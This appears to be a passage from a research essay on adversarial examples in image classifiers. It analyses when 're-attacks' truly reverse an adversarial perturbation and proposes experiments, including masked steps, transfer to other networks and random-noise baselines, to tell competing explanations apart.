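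A re-attack can even restore the label mostly by changing pixels that the attack didn't change. Suppose an attacker lowers 101 of the pixel classifier's values by 0.5 each, which reduces the score to −0.005. Raising all 1,000 values by 0.0006 brings the score back up to 0.001. About 90% of this increase comes from pixels the attack didn't change, and the other 101 are still almost 0.5 below their original values.

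The cosine between the re-attack and −δ in this example is only 0.32. If an attack changes k of n equally weighted values by the same amount and the re-attack changes all of them, the cosine is √(k/n). For 100 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, it is about 0.03. So attacks that change few pixels can produce low cosines even without a curved boundary. The nearly perpendicular re-attacks on HopSkipJump examples need another explanation, but the conclusion is the same, since a perpendicular step removes none of δ. Morimoto and colleagues also say that a re-attack doesn't need to follow −δ exactly, as long as it leads into the original class's region.

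Li and colleagues use a record of past attacks, which sometimes lets them identify the original class without changing the image. This is the limiting case, in which q is zero.

Studies of reversal could avoid this confusion by reporting different kinds of recovery separately. Gong and colleagues do this when they estimate perturbations, measuring the error in the reconstructed pixels, whether the classifier's predictions match, and whether the estimate recovers the image regions that mattered to the attack.

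### Reversing an attack from far past the boundary

A defender of either argument could reply that these attacks stopped too close to the boundary. After an attack of 0.2 on either toy classifier, a step in the exact opposite direction must cancel more than 75% of the perturbation before the label returns. A reversal like that would be much better evidence that the re-attack had undone the attack's changes.

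A re-attack would be informative if it cancelled most of the adversarial perturbation δ without using δ; subtracting a known δ wouldn't count. An experimenter could first subtract δ gradually and record s, the smallest share that must be removed before the original label returns, then compare s with q, the share that the re-attack cancels. In a linear two-class classifier attacked with FGSM, a re-attack with the same method gives q = s. If q is much smaller than s, the re-attack has restored the label mainly by changing something else. Both are close to zero when the adversarial example is just past the decision boundary, so the comparison is useful only when the example is far past it.

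A high q after a large overshoot would show that the gradient still pointed roughly back along the attack's path. This would count against explanations that rely on sharp local irregularities. It wouldn't distinguish subtle features from key ones, because the two toy classifiers give the same q and s at every overshoot.

A successful reversal may be hard to achieve. Worzyk and Kramer's BIM examples on CIFAR-10, which probably lay far past the decision boundary, hardly ever returned to their original class.

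### Tests that could separate the explanations

Telling the explanations apart requires knowing where the re-attack acts, what kind of pattern it contains, or which other networks respond to it. The table lists five tests, with a separate column for bugs because they fit neither explanation.

| Test | Subtle features predict | Key features predict | Bugs predict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the overshoot and examine the part of δ that the re-attack cancels | Mostly fine detail | Mostly the object's shape and contrast | Patterns that differ between networks | Proposal |
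| Confine the reverse step to the object or the background | Either part may restore the class | The object works much better | No consistent difference | Proposal |
| Apply the re-attack to other networks | Helps ordinary networks, with little effect on adversarially trained ones | Helps both | Helps only the attacked network | Proposal |
| Train a new network on reverse steps alone | It recognises real photographs, but does badly once fine detail is gone | It still recognises photographs without fine detail | It learns almost nothing about real classes | Proposal |
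| Replace the reverse step with a random change of the same length | Rarely restores the class | Rarely restores the class | Often restores the class | Partly done |

Researchers seem not to have run the first four on re-attacks, although they have run related experiments on the original perturbations.

To vary the overshoot, the experimenter would attack each image at several strengths and re-attack it until the original label returned. They would then use a blur filter to split the cancelled part of the perturbation δ into coarse and fine detail. Steps that follow the gradient would be better than sign steps, which change every pixel by the same amount. In 5,000 adversarial examples, Xu and colleagues found that the perturbation's strength in each part of an image was a poorer guide to its effect on the logits for iterated FGSM than for three other attacks, because iterated FGSM uses sign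 steps.

An experimenter who also averages re-attacks over many networks can use cosine similarity as a numerical check. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn and colleagues found that averaged perturbations from different attack methods had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.64 on the object, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for perturbations made with a single network. If averaged re-attacks restore the contrast that the attacks removed, their similarity to the reversed average attack should be well above the single-network range.

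**Confining the step.** With a mask M that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the re-attack becomes

$$x' + \eta \cdot M \odot \nabla_x J(x', t)$$

where t is the wrong label and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the gradient pixel by pixel. The experimenter would choose η so that the object and background steps had the same length. Menn and colleagues' object boundaries would provide the masks, and their finding that attacks on the object do more damage suggests what to expect.

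Both explanations would fit if the object step restored the class more often than the background step, because subtle features can also lie on the object. But if the two steps restored it equally often, that would count strongly against the key-feature explanation.

If the result transfers to a second ordinary network, that is evidence against a bug, but the shared feature could be subtle or prominent. Testing an adversarially trained network is more useful because it relies much less on subtle features.

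A small attack may not change that network's label, so the experimenter should measure how much of the lost evidence comes back. Let M(x) be the true class's lead over the wrong class on the second network, in logits, and let x″ be the image after the re-attack. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{M(x'') - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

This only makes sense for images on which the attack noticeably reduced the second network's lead. If key features explain the attack, many images should meet this condition on the adversarially trained network, and R should be clearly above zero. If subtle features explain it, most of the lost lead and most of the recovery should occur on ordinary networks.

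To train a new network on the reverse steps, the experimenter would enlarge each re-attack, place it on plain grey instead of a picture of another class, and label it with its original class.

A re-attack made on a panda may contain traces of the panda's outline even if the classifier doesn't use that outline, because the gradient depends on the picture. To check for this, one could take steps towards random classes from the same pictures, label those steps "panda" anyway, and train another network on them. If this network also recognises pandas, it must have learned from traces of the pictures, and the original result is little evidence of what restored the class.

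**Random changes** are the test with the most evidence. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, random augmentations reversed most bugs but few ordinary PGD examples, and the loss surface had much sharper minima around bugs. This supports the prediction in the last row of the table, although cropping and recolouring aren't the same as adding noise of a fixed length.

If random perturbations are used to reverse adversarial examples, they also need to be applied to clean images for comparison. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random perturbations five times as long as a successful attack typically changed the label of fewer than 5% of images. If random perturbations of the same length restore the correct label for a large share of adversarial examples, the misclassified region around those examples must be less stable than the correctly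 classified region around clean images.

Noise can identify the original class even when it doesn't restore the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add noise η to an image and measure how much each class k gains on the predicted class t:

$$g_k(\eta) = \big[z_k(x'+\eta) - z_t(x'+\eta)\big] - \big[z_k(x') - z_t(x')\big]$$

They average this over many samples of noise and compare the average with what is normal for clean images. If a class gains unusually much, they take it to be the likely original class. On CIFAR-10 they report 92% accuracy on PGD examples and 96% on clean images. Detection and correction worked about equally well whether the attack took 10 steps or 1,000, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the attack stopping at the boundary.

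In a linear classifier, the average gain would be zero, because noise would raise and lower the difference between two logits equally often. The method therefore depends on how the logits curve around the adversarial example. Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit to the particular image, but they say their method works regardless of the origin of adversarial examples. A high correction rate, whether from noise or a gradient, doesn't show which features an attack used.

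Other changes that ignore the gradient are also useful baselines. Morimoto and colleagues report that blurring the whole image restored between 27.1% and 32.2% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. Blurring weakens fine perturbations, but it also makes clean images harder to classify. Without the accuracy on blurred clean images, the result is only weak evidence that the attacks exploit subtle features.

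### When the original class doesn't return

A failed reversal does not by itself show that the attack destroyed the key features. Reversal would fail if there were nothing left to restore, but it can also fail while the original features are still present, because the input moves into a third class, the gradient has changed direction, or the step length is badly chosen.

Rounding can also make a reversal fail. Once the wrong class's logit leads the others by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The part of the loss gradient that should lower the wrong logit then becomes zero, and the remaining part may point in a misleading direction. Computing the gradient from the difference between two logits avoids this, and an experimenter should try it before concluding anything from a failure on very confident examples.

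A failure shows only that this particular re-attack, starting from this point, didn't reach the original class. To test whether any evidence for that class remains, one could measure the shortest step from x′ to every class and check whether the true class is consistently closer than other classes the classifier had ranked low on the clean image. Reaching the true class isn't enough, because even untrained networks give the correct label after a step aimed at it.

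If the true class is closer than the other classes, some of the original evidence has probably survived, but the re-attack led to a different class. If the true class has no advantage, the attack may have removed that evidence. The Feature Disruptive Attack would be a good test of this measurement because it targets the network's features directly, so the true class should lose most of its advantage.
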